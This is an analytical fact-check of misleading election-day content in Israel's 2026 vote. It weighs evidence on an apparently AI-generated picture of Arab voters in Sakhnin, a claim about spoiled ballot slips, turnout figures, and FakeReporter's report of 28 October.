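Comparing the picture with Sakhnin's polling stations could show that the scene was false without establishing whether AI made it. People in Sakhnin vote in a limited number of buildings, mostly schools, and a local resident could say whether the gate and street in the picture belong to any of them. A reverse image search would test whether somebody had reused a photograph from an earlier election. If the search found an older original, the picture would be misleading for a different reason, and FakeReporter would be wrong that AI generated it.

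Without FakeReporter's method, the finding must be judged mostly by who made it and how easy it would be to refute. FakeReporter spent much of the war authenticating pictures, and it publicly made a categorical statement about a sitting prime minister. A genuine photograph has a photographer, an original file and usually other frames taken seconds before and after. Channel 14 could have settled the question by producing any of these, and neither Kahan nor Sky News Arabia reports that it did. The picture was very probably AI-generated, though the finding would be easier to assess if the method were available.

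A fake picture was also unnecessary for showing that Arabs were voting, because real ones were available. News photographers were in Arab towns all day, and Middle East Monitor illustrated its article about the accusation with an Anadolu photograph of Arab citizens voting in Nazareth that day. Perhaps none of the real pictures showed as large a crowd, though.

### Who made it, and what Netanyahu knew

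No published account identifies who made the picture. Channel 14's staff may have taken it from social media or from a viewer without checking, which would have been careless. They may instead have generated it as an illustration, and an editor who ordered a synthetic crowd and presented it as Sakhnin would have deliberately deceived the audience.

The sources also do not establish whether Netanyahu knew. His team could plausibly say that they had shared a national television channel's news report in good faith. That defence is weakened by the fact that his accounts had published AI material for months and had labelled at least some of it. Mendel notes AI labels on a clip of Abbas smoking a water pipe and another of Netanyahu playing chess. People who publish such material every week know what image generators can produce, and the descriptions of the crowd picture do not mention a label.

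The other is the timing. The Joint List's accusation was in the international press by 4:47 p.m., and the post with the veiled women went up at 6:07 p.m. If that was the disputed picture, Netanyahu's account was still using it at least 80 minutes after his opponents had publicly called it fake. If it was a different one, the account kept posting pictures of Arab voters despite the dispute. Neither possibility proves that he or his staff believed the accusation, and a campaign has good reason to dismiss what its rivals say on election day. But the later a post went up that evening, the harder it is for them to claim they didn't know about the complaint.

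### What the turnout figures show

The written claims have to be considered separately. The Central Elections Committee publishes turnout about every two hours on election day and also releases figures for individual towns.

National turnout at 4 p.m. was the highest ever for that hour, according to The Times of Israel's *Turnout hits historic high as Israel votes* (2026). The 8 p.m. figure comes from Druckman (2026), *Arab voter turnout surges as parties projected to nearly double their seats*. The early-evening figures for Arab towns come from *نسبة التصويت في البلدات العربية تبلغ 63.5%* (2026), on the Arabic-language news site Bokra, and from The Jerusalem Post's *Arab voter turnout surges past 2022 figures as haredi strongholds lag behind* (2026). After the polls closed, Kul al-Arab published committee data in *نسب التصويت في البلدات العربية* (2026) showing that Sakhnin had the highest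 turnout of any Arab city.

| Place | Time | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Israel | 2 p.m. | 44.9% | Graham-Harrison |
| All Israel | 4 p.m. | 55.7% | The Times of Israel |
| All Israel | 6 p.m. | 66.7% | Bokra |
| All Israel | 8 p.m. | 74.3% | Druckman |
| Arab towns together | early evening | 63.5% | Bokra |
| Umm al-Fahm | 6 p.m. | 56.1% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Taibe | 6 p.m. | 68% | Bokra |
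| Druze towns | early evening | 46.6% | Bokra |
| Sakhnin | published 11:41 p.m. | 86.8% | Kul al-Arab |

Netanyahu's claim that Arab turnout was higher than usual was true. About 53% of Arab citizens voted in 2022, and in 2026 Arab towns had passed that level by early evening, hours before polls closed. Even in Umm al-Fahm, where voting was relatively slow, turnout at 6 p.m. was already almost five points above the town's final 2022 figure of 51.33%. Afterwards, the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Rise in Voter Turnout in Arab Society* described a "sharp rise" and extraordinary mobilisation among the Arab minority.

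The claim of unusual crowding is harder to test, because the committee counts voters, not queues. Suppose a polling station has 600 registered voters and is open for 15 hours. At Sakhnin's turnout of 86.8%, about 35 people an hour would vote, or one every 1.7 minutes. At a turnout of 60%, the rate would be 24 an hour. A single station could handle either rate without much of a queue if people arrived evenly, but they never do. Schools also often house several stations, and one with eight of them would have had about 280 people an hour coming through its gate, and more at busy times. Real crowds in Sakhnin are therefore quite likely, and the town named in the caption was the Arab city with the highest turnout in the country. Kahan's headline about queues "that never were" is right about the picture but would be too strong as a description of the day.

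### Were Arabs outvoting the right?

The emergency call relied on the claim that Arabs were voting in high numbers while the right stayed at home. Turnout in Arab towns was high only compared with the past, and it was lower than in the rest of the country that day.

How far Arab turnout lagged depends on when the local figures were recorded. Bokra compared turnout of 63.5% in Arab towns with 66.7% nationwide at 6 p.m., but warned that the local figures came from different times. If Arab towns have about 15% of eligible voters and their figure is also from 6 p.m., turnout in the rest of the country was about 67.3%, a gap of close to four points. If most of the local figures were from nearer to 8 p.m., when Bokra's article was on the site, they should be compared with national turnout of 74.3%, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 13 points. Tibi said that afternoon that the gap with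 Jewish towns was still large. On either assumption, Arab citizens were voting at a lower rate than Jewish citizens, which the post did not mention.

Nobody could have verified at the time that turnout among right-wing voters was low, because ballots are secret and the committee publishes figures by place. The nearest substitute is turnout in places that usually vote for the right, which gave Netanyahu's claim some support. The Jerusalem Post reported that turnout was lagging in strongholds of the haredim, the ultra-Orthodox Jews whose parties were among his closest allies. These communities tend to vote in very high numbers. Turnout was also low in the Druze towns, where Likud and other Zionist parties win many votes.

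These groups are only part of the right, and the national figures point the other way. By 8 p.m. turnout had already passed the final 2022 figure of 70.6%. Because turnout in Arab towns was below the national average, the record had to come mainly from other places, where a great many right-wing voters live. The figures do not show whether both camps were voting heavily or whether turnout had risen faster on the left and centre than on the right. The claim had a real basis in the ultra-Orthodox towns but was unsupported as a statement about right-wing voters in general.

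Arab campaigners worried that turnout was too low, although Likud could present the same figures as a flood of Arab voters. In a 6:40 p.m. headline, Bokra, a site trying to get Arabs to the polls, reported that turnout in Taibe had reached "only" 68% by 6 p.m. and urged readers to vote. The national figure for 6 p.m. was lower.

### "A government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi"

This last claim was a prediction and is best read as campaign talk, but it can be partly checked. Druckman reported that exit polls gave the Joint List and Ra'am 16 to 18 seats between them. That is a strong result, but it is less than a third of the 61 seats needed for a majority, so the two men could not form a government on their own. They could, however, supply the seats that another candidate lacked.

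The projected seats also exaggerate the growth in Arab voting. Druckman's headline had the Arab parties nearly doubling their 2022 total of ten seats. The three main Arab lists won about 10.7% of the vote that year, but Balad's 2.9% fell below the threshold and earned no seats. Had all those votes counted, they would have been worth about 13 seats. A good part of the jump from ten to 16 or more therefore came from votes that counted this time, and the rest from new voters.

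One of those was Maysa Nasser, a librarian from an Arab town in the north. Al-Monitor's *Arab Israelis proud of high election turnout, uncertain for future* (2026) reports that she voted for the first time because of the racism she had felt from the government, and that many others voted out of fury at Netanyahu. It also reports that Arab lawmakers won a record number of seats and could now unseat him if the Jewish opposition parties overcame their reluctance to work with them. Netanyahu was right that Arab votes could cost him his job, but describing the alternative as a government "of" Abbas and Tibi was a considerable exaggeration.

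## The post about spoiled ballot slips

The other post that FakeReporter flagged also began as a Channel 14 report. The channel alleged that somebody was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties, and Netanyahu shared the report on election day. A picture of a crumpled slip and a call to the public to check their slips accompanied the report. Kahan paraphrases all this in one sentence and does not say whether the picture and the appeal came from the channel or from Netanyahu. He also does not identify a culprit or town, or give a number of cases. Kahan reports that the post had hundreds of thousands of views, compared with 2 million for the crowd post.

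The post probably went up in the morning. Kahan writes that the Central Elections Committee hurried to respond, and Ynet had published the committee's denial by 12:24 p.m. If Netanyahu shared the report later than that, he was repeating an allegation that the committee had already denied.

Nobody seems to have said that an image generator made the picture of the slip. Kahan's finding concerns only the Sakhnin crowd, though his introduction refers to "AI images" that the prime minister spread, and a hurried reader could easily take the plural to cover both posts. Generating the picture would have had little point, because anyone with a slip and a phone can crumple the slip and photograph it in seconds. For the same reason, even a genuine picture cannot show who crumpled the slip or whether it was ever in a polling station.

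### What the committee said

In the statement that Ettinger quotes, the committee said that "as of now" there were no indications of systematic spoiling, that it dealt immediately with every individual case brought to its attention, and that people should rely only on its official channels. Ynet's headline left out the word "systematic", which made the denial broader than the committee's.

Kahan's version, published the next day, is stronger in a different way, because he writes that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling. By 12:24 p.m. the polls had been open for less than five and a half hours, and officials could hardly have inspected the trays at thousands of polling stations. The committee may have issued a fuller statement later in the day, but the one Ettinger quotes means only that the reports reaching the committee did not form a pattern.

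That is still fairly good evidence. The representatives of Likud and its allies on the polling station committees had a strong incentive to report damaged slips, and a scheme large enough to matter should have produced similar complaints from many places by midday. The committee later spent six days on checks covering 9,069 polling stations. It found no sign that anyone had compromised the election or changed its result, Israel National News reported on 4 November.

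Neither Ettinger nor Kahan describes the individual cases. These could have included torn or scribbled slips, or a tray missing one party's slips. Other irregularities were in the news that morning. Walla's *מעטפה פתוחה ובתוכה פתק* (2026) (roughly, "An open envelope with a slip inside") reported a complaint from a polling station in Beersheba at 10:44 a.m. An open envelope is a different problem from a damaged slip, but on election day reports of both can easily create a general impression that something is wrong.

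### What happens to a damaged slip

At 3:42 p.m., Israel National News' *Elections Committee clarifies* (2026) carried the official advice to ask the polling clerk for a proper slip. Voters who had to write a list's letters on a blank slip were to use blue ink.

Replacing a slip with one from outside is riskier. In a voter guide published two days before the election, Ettinger warned that a slip printed at home or cut out of a newspaper is void. Parties may print their own slips, but only to the committee's specifications, so Ettinger recommended using only the slips behind the screen. Up to three identical slips in an envelope count as one vote, but four or more void the vote.

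A slip can still count even if the voter misses the damage. On election evening the committee's presidium, headed by Sohlberg, sent instructions to the vote counters. According to Baruch (2026), in *Central Elections Committee*, the general rule was to count a vote unless there was no way to treat it as valid. Baruch's Hebrew report explains that a tiny hole, dirt or a scribble that the voter evidently did not make need not void a slip, and neither need a printing flaw, as long as the choice of list is clear. His examples do not include creases, but a crumpled slip normally still shows its letters, so it should count under the same principle.

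The instructions were stricter about marks that could identify the voter. Counters were to set aside a slip with such a mark until they had finished the box. If they found another with the same flaw, both counted; otherwise, the slip was void.

This rule makes it hard to spoil slips in bulk. If somebody draws the same small star on a stack of Likud slips and 30 voters use them without noticing, the counters will find 30 matching slips and accept them all. To void 30 votes, the saboteur would need 30 different marks, each distinctive enough to look like a signal from the voter but faint enough for the voter to overlook. The instructions came out less than two hours before the polls closed, too late to deter anyone, but they limited the harm from any tampering earlier in the day.

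### How much of the claim holds up

The advice to check a slip was sound and similar to what the committee and the press were telling voters. It could backfire only if alarmed voters brought slips from home or tried to fix a damaged one with a pen. If the post had contained nothing else, FakeReporter would have had little reason to list it.

Officials expected isolated damage to slips and had procedures for it. Slips can be damaged without sabotage, because they crease as people leaf through a tray and printers make mistakes. To show that somebody was targeting the right, Channel 14 would have needed evidence that right-wing parties' slips were damaged more than other parties' slips.

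The claim that had no support was that the spoiling was organised. According to Ettinger's guide, 29,851 votes were invalid for all reasons in 2022, about 0.63% of those cast. With 5 million valid votes, one seat is worth about 41,700. Voiding one seat's worth of right-wing votes would mean spoiling between four and five at each of the 9,069 polling stations that the committee checked, and would bring the national total of invalid votes to more than double the 2022 figure. The saboteurs would have to damage many more slips than that, because some voters would notice.

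A close result can depend on far fewer votes. Meretz missed the electoral threshold by only about 4,000 votes in 2022, and a small right-wing party could have been just as vulnerable in 2026. But a saboteur would have had to guess which party would end up so close, and then void a vote at nearly every second polling station. This doesn't rule out a scheme, but a real one would have left much better evidence than Channel 14's picture.

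The post's weakness was that it combined sensible advice with the suggestion that somebody was systematically attacking the right's votes, so a reader who accepted the advice also took in the suggestion. The Seventh Eye's *The False Narratives Playbook* (2026), the guide containing its list of 11 narratives, had already cautioned that even warnings about fraud claims may mix manipulation with genuine concerns.

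### Earlier fraud claims

Netanyahu had made accusations of this kind before. In April 2019, Likud sent observers with hidden cameras into Arab polling stations, and the public relations firm behind the operation later boasted that it had helped push Arab turnout below 50%. Netanyahu failed to form a government after that election, and Israel voted again in September.

Before that second vote, Netanyahu pushed for a law allowing cameras in polling stations and said fraud had cost him his majority in April. Wootliff examined whether cameras could have changed that result in *Netanyahu claims his Knesset majority was stolen from him*. Less than 36 hours before the polls opened, Netanyahu said the new election was being "stolen" too. He blamed fraud in Arab communities and accused the authorities of not investigating it properly. In *Netanyahu alleges ‘rampant’ Arab voter fraud scandal, but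 his claim is unfounded*, Magid (2019) cites an official who said Likud's representatives had faced threats, but that those incidents did not amount to voter fraud.

In both the 2019 claim and the slip post, Netanyahu alleged tampering before the votes had been counted and used a real but smaller problem in place of evidence of a large one. In 2019 he blamed Arab communities for the alleged fraud, but Kahan's account of the slip post includes no named culprit.

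A later and better-known accusation is a poorer comparison because it had nothing to do with ballots. In June 2021, as Bennett and Lapid prepared to replace him, Netanyahu spoke of "the worst election scam in the history of our country", according to The Media Line's *Netanyahu Claims Unprecedented Election Fraud as End Nears*. He was accusing Bennett of breaking campaign promises about whom he would govern with.

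### Did Channel 14 prepare the ground?

At 3:10 p.m. on election day, The Seventh Eye published Shuki Tausig's article *נתניהו מביא לשיא את הקמפיין השקרי על "גניבת הבחירות"* (roughly, "Netanyahu brings the false 'stolen election' campaign to its peak"). Tausig accuses Channel 14 of laying the foundations for a false story of fraud and rigging by blaming political rivals and undermining trust in the elections committee and its chair. He also accuses Netanyahu of bringing the campaign to its peak that day, "as expected".

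Other reports from the time give plenty of support for the idea that the story was around before anyone voted. On 31 August The Seventh Eye warned that a "stolen election" campaign was warming up and might break out once the polls closed. By 13 October the claim was prominent enough in Likud's propaganda for two television journalists, Noga Nir-Neeman and Gil Tamari, to debunk it on air. Their rebuttal is one of the cases in *כך הפריכו עיתונאים שקרים ומניפולציות לקראת בחירות אוקטובר 2026* (roughly, "How journalists debunked lies and manipulation before the October 2026 election"; Tausig, 2026). On 14 October Sohlberg, who had been touring the regional election committees, told Ynet that it was impossible to steal the election.

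On 22 October, Yuval Karni described in Ynet a campaign accusing Sohlberg and his committee of bias against the right. FakeReporter had analysed thousands of accounts belonging to coalition supporters and concluded that conditions were right for a claim that the election had been stolen. It was therefore already looking for such claims five days before Netanyahu shared the slip report. This may have made it quicker to see a pattern in his post, but the lack of evidence for systematic spoiling does not depend on what FakeReporter expected.

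Netanyahu was talking about tricks before the polls opened. On 26 October, Maariv's *נתניהו מזהיר מ"תרגיל מכוער"* (2026; roughly, "Netanyahu warns of an 'ugly trick'") put his warning above a guide to the mistakes that can void a vote. The headline doesn't name the trick, so it is only suggestive, but it shows him linking foul play with invalid votes the day before Channel 14's picture of a slip.

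The case against Channel 14 in particular is less complete. In The Seventh Eye's survey of June and July broadcasts, "election theft" appeared on all five main channels and was not among the leading narratives. The best-documented fraud claim of the summer came from a guest on i24, Zvi Sukkot of Religious Zionism, who said on 22 June that there had been fraud at Arab polling stations for years and that cameras had drastically reduced it. Channel 14 again accounted for more than half of the instances in The Seventh Eye's September survey, but that share covers all narratives, including ones about the history of the war and women in the army, so it does not show that the channel aired the most claims of election theft.

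Some of the talk of rigging may have started abroad. On 13 October Ynet quoted Dean Livne, the committee's acting director general, as saying that foreign states were running an influence campaign in which bots echoed messages meant to make people think the election was rigged. Foreign bots and Channel 14 can spread the same story without working together, which makes it harder to say how much of the distrust the channel caused.

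The *Playbook*'s method for recognising conspiracy theories is little help here. It lists seven features and treats two or three as enough. The slip story has at least two of them, an assumption of malicious intent and a sense of persecution, but so would an accurate report that somebody had sabotaged a party's slips.

The evidence supports The Seventh Eye's use of the word "campaign" fairly well if it means a theme that Channel 14, Likud and their supporters repeated for weeks. The evidence for a plan coordinated between the channel and Netanyahu's staff is circumstantial. It consists of the channel's personal ties to his circle and his readiness to share its reports, and he could have shared a useful story from an allied channel without any prior arrangement.

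Likud's conduct later on election day can also be read both ways. Baruch reports that the party asked Sohlberg to extend voting, citing exceptional crowding and long queues. Its lawyer, Ilan Bombach, argued that people might otherwise lose their chance to vote, and Shas and Otzma Yehudit joined the request. Yashar said nothing exceptional had happened and the real purpose was to build a basis for claims against the integrity of the election. The presidium refused, and the polls closed at ten. Yashar's suspicion fits the earlier talk of theft, but turnout was at a record high that afternoon, and asking for more time was a reasonable response to real queues.

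Neither Channel 14 nor Likud seems to have answered The Seventh Eye's article directly. Persico (2026) reports in *סולברג סירב לפעול נגד הפרת חוקי הבחירות בערוץ 14* (roughly, "Sohlberg refused to act against Channel 14's breaches of election law") that Sohlberg declined to act against the channel on the eve of the vote. He found no proof that it was breaking election law and called its treatment of Netanyahu's opponents only "a little unpleasant". The ruling does not establish that the channel's fraud stories were true, but it is some evidence against the accusation that Sohlberg was biased against the right.

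Netanyahu came closest to replying on 15 November, when he addressed a different allegation. He told Ynet that a report accusing his office of planting information about a "stolen election" was a lie and grounds for a libel suit.

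## What FakeReporter's report of 28 October found

Netanyahu's two posts were the best-known of the cases in FakeReporter's report, which was released on Wednesday 28 October. Ynet published Kahan's article about the report at 6:40 p.m. that day, less than 21 hours after the polls closed. The findings are known mainly through that article. Kahan calls the report a comprehensive study, but he describes a collection of cases that together had more than 3 million views.

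FakeReporter listed at least six findings. Besides the crowd picture and the report of spoiled slips, they included an invented story about a truck full of cash, a distorted message from a Druze leader, an online network linked to Iran, and the use of the likeness of Shiri Bibas, whom Palestinian gunmen abducted on 7 October 2023.

Kahan writes that politicians, influencers and media outlets spread this material, and that it was meant to sway public opinion, frighten voters and undermine trust in the real results. He also calls the posts about Arab turnout an "orchestrated" scare campaign. Intent and coordination are harder to establish than whether a picture is fake. Several people pushed the same theme on the same day, but allies who read each other's posts can do that without coordinating.

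### How FakeReporter finds its cases

In 2023, according to Wikipedia, trained experts at FakeReporter analysed the posts that its volunteers flagged. The group began accepting reports in Arabic in 2024. It probably worked much the same way on election day, but no published account confirms this.

A list that starts with volunteers depends on what they happen to see. They could hardly miss a post by the prime minister, but they would learn of a message in a closed WhatsApp group only if one of its members passed it on. FakeReporter also had no known sampling rule, such as a fixed set of accounts to follow all day or a minimum number of views for inclusion. The report can therefore support statements about the posts it lists, but not about how common such posts were.

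The cases also needed different kinds of checking. A researcher has to find and read the original to expose a distorted quotation. For a story about a truck full of money, the researcher has to ask the police and the party concerned, and even then mostly establishes that nobody has any evidence for it. Linking accounts to a foreign state is hardest, because the platforms hold the login records and outsiders see only public traces such as shared pictures and posting times.

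"Misleading" has to be read broadly to cover all this. A post can be misleading even if the person posting it did not know the content was false, whereas "disinformation", which Kahan also uses, normally implies intent. A misleading post can also contain true statements, such as the claim of higher Arab turnout.

### The truck, the sheikh, Shiri Bibas and Iran

An anonymous Telegram channel called "Israel News Uncensored", with 123,000 followers, claimed that senior figures in Ra'am had led a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash, to be handed out to voters in envelopes. Kahan calls the story a baseless fabrication. In 200-shekel notes, the highest denomination in circulation, that sum is 40,000 notes, which weigh about 40 kilograms and would fit in one or two large suitcases, so a truck would be unnecessary. At one note per voter, the money would have bought 40,000 votes, or roughly one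 seat.

Police were also investigating suspected vote-buying. HaKol HaYehudi, a right-wing news site, reported the case in *מעטפות מזומנים, פתקי רע"ם ולוגו התנועה האסלאמית* (2026; roughly, "Cash envelopes, Ra'am slips and the Islamic Movement logo"). Investigators in the south arrested at least three activists from Ra'am and the Islamic Movement, the religious organisation from which the party grew, with thousands of shekels in cash, envelopes and lists of voters. A district court overturned a magistrate's decision and ordered that all the suspects stay in custody. Their detention does not establish guilt. The site is hostile to Arab parties, but others can easily check its account of the arrests and court orders.

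The police case doesn't support the truck story, since even 9,000 shekels would pay only 45 people at 200 shekels a vote. But the case helps explain why somebody might have believed the story, because both involved envelopes and the same party, and only the scale of the truck story was absurd. A reader who saw only FakeReporter's finding could wrongly conclude that all talk of vote-buying for Ra'am was invented.

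FakeReporter also reported that an X account called "Meluchadim News" (the name means "united" and plays on "Likud") claimed Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif had told Israel's Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority, to vote Likud. Tarif is their spiritual leader, and the account had distorted an old message in which he thanked Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria. The claim had already been debunked when the account revived it.

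Shiri Bibas was one of the best-known Israeli victims of the Hamas-led attack. Gunmen took her and her two small sons from Kibbutz Nir Oz, and all three died in captivity. Footage of her clutching the boys became one of the attack's defining images. Kahan lists the use of her likeness among the main findings, but that phrase could describe either an AI-generated image or a real photograph with invented words beside it, so it does not justify counting this case as a deepfake. Either way, her likeness would have had an emotional force that the other material lacked.

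The last finding was a network with suspected links to Iran. Ynet's subheading uses the word "suspected" for the Iranian interference, while the article's opening describes a network "linked to" Iran, which is a little firmer. "Suspected" is the better word for a finding that came out within a day, although FakeReporter may have been following the network for longer. It had dealt with similar networks before. Ynetnews reported, for example, that the Iranian-run fan group for Naama Lazimi stayed online despite repeated alerts to Meta and Israeli cyber officials.

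An Iranian link does not show which party the network helped, because an operation meant to make Israelis distrust one another can use either camp. The "Daniel Omer" post that Al-Monitor (2026) described in August threatened Netanyahu, but his supporters used it.

Sorting the findings by type shows how little of the list definitely involved AI.

| Finding | Who spread it | What was misleading | Reach given by Kahan |
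|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd in Sakhnin | Channel 14, Netanyahu | AI-generated image beside a partly true claim | More than 2 million views |
| Spoiled right-wing slips | Channel 14, Netanyahu | Claim without evidence, with a picture that could not prove it | Hundreds of thousands of views |
| Truck with 8 million shekels | Israel News Uncensored | Invented story | Channel with 123,000 followers |
| Tarif's supposed instruction | Meluchadim News | Real message out of context | No separate figure |
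| Shiri Bibas's likeness | Unclear | Either a synthetic image or real material | No separate figure |
| Network linked to Iran | Accounts in the network | Concealed identity of the operators | No separate figure |

The network doesn't fit any of the usual types. A fake account can mislead people about who is speaking even when what it posts is true.

Only the crowd picture is clearly AI-generated, though AI may have been used elsewhere without visible signs. FakeReporter's co-founder Achiya Schatz told the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism that the problem was not limited to deepfakes, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) on election day. He said AI was increasingly driving small campaigns for specific audiences, through channels including text messages, Telegram and WhatsApp, and that these were easy to expand because nobody had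 to write each message. A person or a language model could have written the truck story, and the text would look much the same.

### What 3 million views can show

According to the report, the posts had more than 3 million views in total, and the post with the crowd picture had more than 2 million of them. Both figures are lower bounds, so that post's share of the views could be lower or higher than two thirds. It would be 51% if the post had 2 million views and the total was 3.9 million, and 94% if the post had 2.9 million and the total was 3.1 million.

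A somewhat better estimate is possible if the figures were rounded down, as is usual, so that "more than 3 million" means less than 4 million. "Hundreds of thousands" for the slip post means at least 200,000. Netanyahu's two posts then had at least 2.2 million of fewer than 4 million views, or at least 55%. The share could be close to 100% if the other cases added very little. The prime minister's posts very probably made up most of the exposure that FakeReporter counted, but the figures do not support a more precise estimate.

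That is his share of the views in FakeReporter's list, not of the views of all the misleading content Israelis saw that day, which nobody measured. Adding a single opposition post with 2 million views would raise the total from 3 million to 5 million and cut the share of his 2.2 million from 73% to 44%. Netanyahu also has one of the largest political followings in Israel, so almost anything he posts will get more views than a post from an anonymous account. His large share is better evidence of how widely a false picture can spread once a prime minister shares it than of how much false material other people were producing.

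It is also unclear how FakeReporter added up the views. On X, views of a simple repost count toward the original post, but a quote post has its own count. If Almog Cohen or Yinon Magal quoted the crowd post, the 3 million may or may not include views of their quote posts. Telegram counts views separately, and a channel's 123,000 followers show how many people could have seen the truck story, not how many did.

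The 3 million is also a count of views, not of people. If a fifth of those views came from abroad and each Israeli viewer accounted for three views of the listed posts on average, the audience would be 800,000 Israelis. Those assumptions are only illustrative, and reasonable changes to them could easily halve or double the result.

The count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who saw the reports on Channel 14's television broadcasts or received a screenshot from someone they knew. The Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR) cites the Israel Internet Association's figure that 65% of Israelis use Telegram, and says some popular channels passed half a million subscribers in the first days of the war in February 2026. Israel News Uncensored was a medium-sized channel by that standard, and many of its stories may have been read most widely in private groups that researchers couldn't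 enter.

It is even harder to estimate how many viewers the crowd post persuaded. Many of them followed Netanyahu and already meant to vote for him. The post was an attempt to get supporters to the polls, so any effect would be more on turnout than on choice of party. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar right-wing voters who did and did not see the post before the polls closed, which FakeReporter's figures do not allow.

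There is some reason to expect small effects. An article by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) on Hungary's 2026 election quotes the geopolitical analyst Botond Feledy, who saw little good evidence that election-day disinformation can steer people's votes. But this is one analyst's view of another country, and it concerns which way people vote, which Netanyahu's post was probably not meant to change.

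### Selected cases and the missing opposition

The Seventh Eye used a more systematic method in its television survey, which Persico (2026) presented in *Hundreds of Instances of False Election Propaganda Narratives on TV Channels*. The survey covered a defined set of broadcasts, so it could show how the false narratives were divided among the channels. FakeReporter's list does not cover a defined set of posts, so it can't be used to calculate similar proportions. Its strength is that it named particular posts while people were still sharing them, and anyone can dispute each finding separately.

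All the cases with a clear political direction helped the right. The crowd, the truck and the slips gave right-wing voters something to fear, and Tarif's supposed instruction was a false endorsement of Likud. The Bibas item and the Iranian network could have helped either side.

False claims against Likud were also circulating. At 8:25 a.m. on election day, Ettinger reported on Ynet that the Central Elections Committee had rejected a claim that Likud representatives were tracking voters at polling stations. It isn't clear who made it or how many people saw it. If it spread widely, it belonged in a report on the day's misleading content as much as the slip story did, since both were claims that the other side was interfering at polling stations, and the committee denied both.

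Opposition parties were targets too. The day before the vote, according to Walla's *לפיד מקים חמ"ל, איזנקוט מזהיר* (2026; roughly, "Lapid sets up a war room, Eisenkot warns"), Eisenkot warned of fake messages in his name. Lapid was setting up a team to monitor posts and send corrections to WhatsApp groups within minutes. A party's own team has an incentive to overlook its side's falsehoods, but it could reach people before they voted.

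The list may be lopsided because right-wing politicians and channels produced more of the day's false content, which would fit The Seventh Eye's count and Likud's heavy use of AI over the summer. Or FakeReporter may have looked harder for false content from the right. Wikipedia describes tracking Israeli far-right groups as part of FakeReporter's work, and its founders' politics make the suspicion reasonable. Both explanations may be true, and the list can't distinguish between them because it has no sampling rule.

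FakeReporter also had only a day to produce the report. According to *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026), police working against domestic influence campaigns had taken down two social media networks by the eve of the vote, but admitted they could identify only a fraction of the people behind the manipulation. FakeReporter, which has no power to demand records from anyone, could not have done much better in the time it had.

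Some misleading stories can also be spotted only by comparing several versions. On 10 November the independent news site HaMakom published Zommer's *טרור הקלפיות* (2026; roughly, "Polling-station terror"), about a video from a polling station in Rahat. Zommer found that Channel 14 and Ad Kan, a right-wing group that conducts undercover investigations, had published the same video three times with a different story each time. The party for which somebody had supposedly offered a bribe changed between versions. Observers from Likud and Religious Zionism had given the video to the channel. A check for AI-generated footage would have missed this, because the problem was in the stories attached to the video.

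FakeReporter also issued a separate warning on X on 28 October, at 5:54 p.m. according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. It said government supporters had been claiming since the previous day that turnout at Arab polling stations was "illogical" and pointed to fraud, bribery or foreign interference. It named the prime minister's son, Yair Netanyahu, as one of the biggest spreaders of these claims.

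## Reactions, and what followed the vote

While people were still voting, the Joint List called the crowd picture fabricated and argued that it could discourage some people from voting by making Arab turnout look high, according to EconoTimes. In Haberler's blunter version, the alliance accused Netanyahu of sharing the image to mislead Arab voters.

Most of Netanyahu's critics complained that he was frightening Jewish voters. The Joint List was worried about its own supporters, because someone in Nazareth who believes crowds are already at the polls may decide to stay home. In a video reply addressed to those supporters, Tibi agreed that Arab turnout had risen, then told Arab voters that they could still narrow the gap with Jewish towns.

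The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the picture had this effect. People are often more willing to vote when they think others like them are voting, so a picture of a crowd could also have encouraged Arab citizens to vote. The posts were in Hebrew and urged readers to vote Mahal, so Arab citizens were a secondary audience at most. The Joint List also had its own reason to make the charge, since "Netanyahu wants you to stay at home" is a good slogan for increasing Arab turnout.

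Other Arab politicians called the tactic racist and inflammatory, Cornwell reported for Reuters. He described the posts as a last-ditch push by Netanyahu and his far-right partners to get their own supporters to vote, and their wording supports that description. But posts meant to mobilise Likud voters can still be racist. A party may warn its voters that a rival list is doing well, and the post about "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi" can be defended as such a warning. The emergency call is harder to defend, because it presented high turnout among Arab citizens, whomever they voted for, as a danger to the Jewish state.

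### Silence about the picture

Netanyahu, Likud and Channel 14 do not seem to have publicly answered the charge about the picture, and no deletion, correction or late label has come to light. Their silence is weak evidence, because a campaign would have kept quiet if it knew the picture was synthetic, or if it had been fooled and saw no benefit in drawing attention to it.

The Jewish opposition seems to have been just as quiet about the picture, with no known statement from Eisenkot, Bennett or Yair Golan. Two days after the vote, Eisenkot accused Netanyahu of leading "an illegitimate influence campaign", but he was talking about claims of fraud. Golan condemned an ugly campaign against Arab citizens, also after the polls had closed. They may have kept quiet on election day for tactical reasons. Likud had spent ten months telling Jewish voters that these men would govern with Abbas and Tibi,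 and defending Arab turnout that afternoon would have helped Likud make that case.

No complaint about the picture to the Central Elections Committee or the police has surfaced, and neither has a ruling under the marking rule. There was little reason to petition, since the post could no longer affect the vote once polls closed at ten that night. A ruling would still have been useful, because nobody has tested whether a party leader who shares a broadcaster's item "publishes" it.

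X does not appear to have acted. The only reported response on the platform is the users' Community Note that Mendel saw under the 6:07 p.m. post of veiled women. That post may not have contained the picture FakeReporter examined. The note was up by midnight, when Mendel last edited his article, but he does not say whether it appeared before the polls closed.

### How the coverage changed

In the space of two days, the picture went from something Netanyahu vouched for to something two outside organisations called fake.

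| Israel time | Report | Description of the picture | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October, 4:47 p.m. | Middle East Monitor | Fake | Joint List |
| 27 October, 5:09 p.m. | Haberler | Fake and AI-generated | Joint List |
| 27 October | Cornwell | An image that Netanyahu "said" showed Arabs waiting to vote | Netanyahu |
| 27 October, 7:47 p.m. | EconoTimes | AI-generated | Joint List, through Anadolu |
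| 28 October, 6:40 p.m. | Kahan | Entirely fake, made with an image generator | FakeReporter |
| 29 October | Sky News Arabia | "Fake" | BBC |

Cornwell's "he said" was a sensible choice for an agency reporter on deadline because it reported Netanyahu's claim without endorsing it, although a hurried reader could easily remember the queue and miss the attribution. Middle East Monitor put the accusation in its headline and attributed it to the Arab alliance. That was also fair, but at that hour the only source readers had for the accusation was a party competing in the election.

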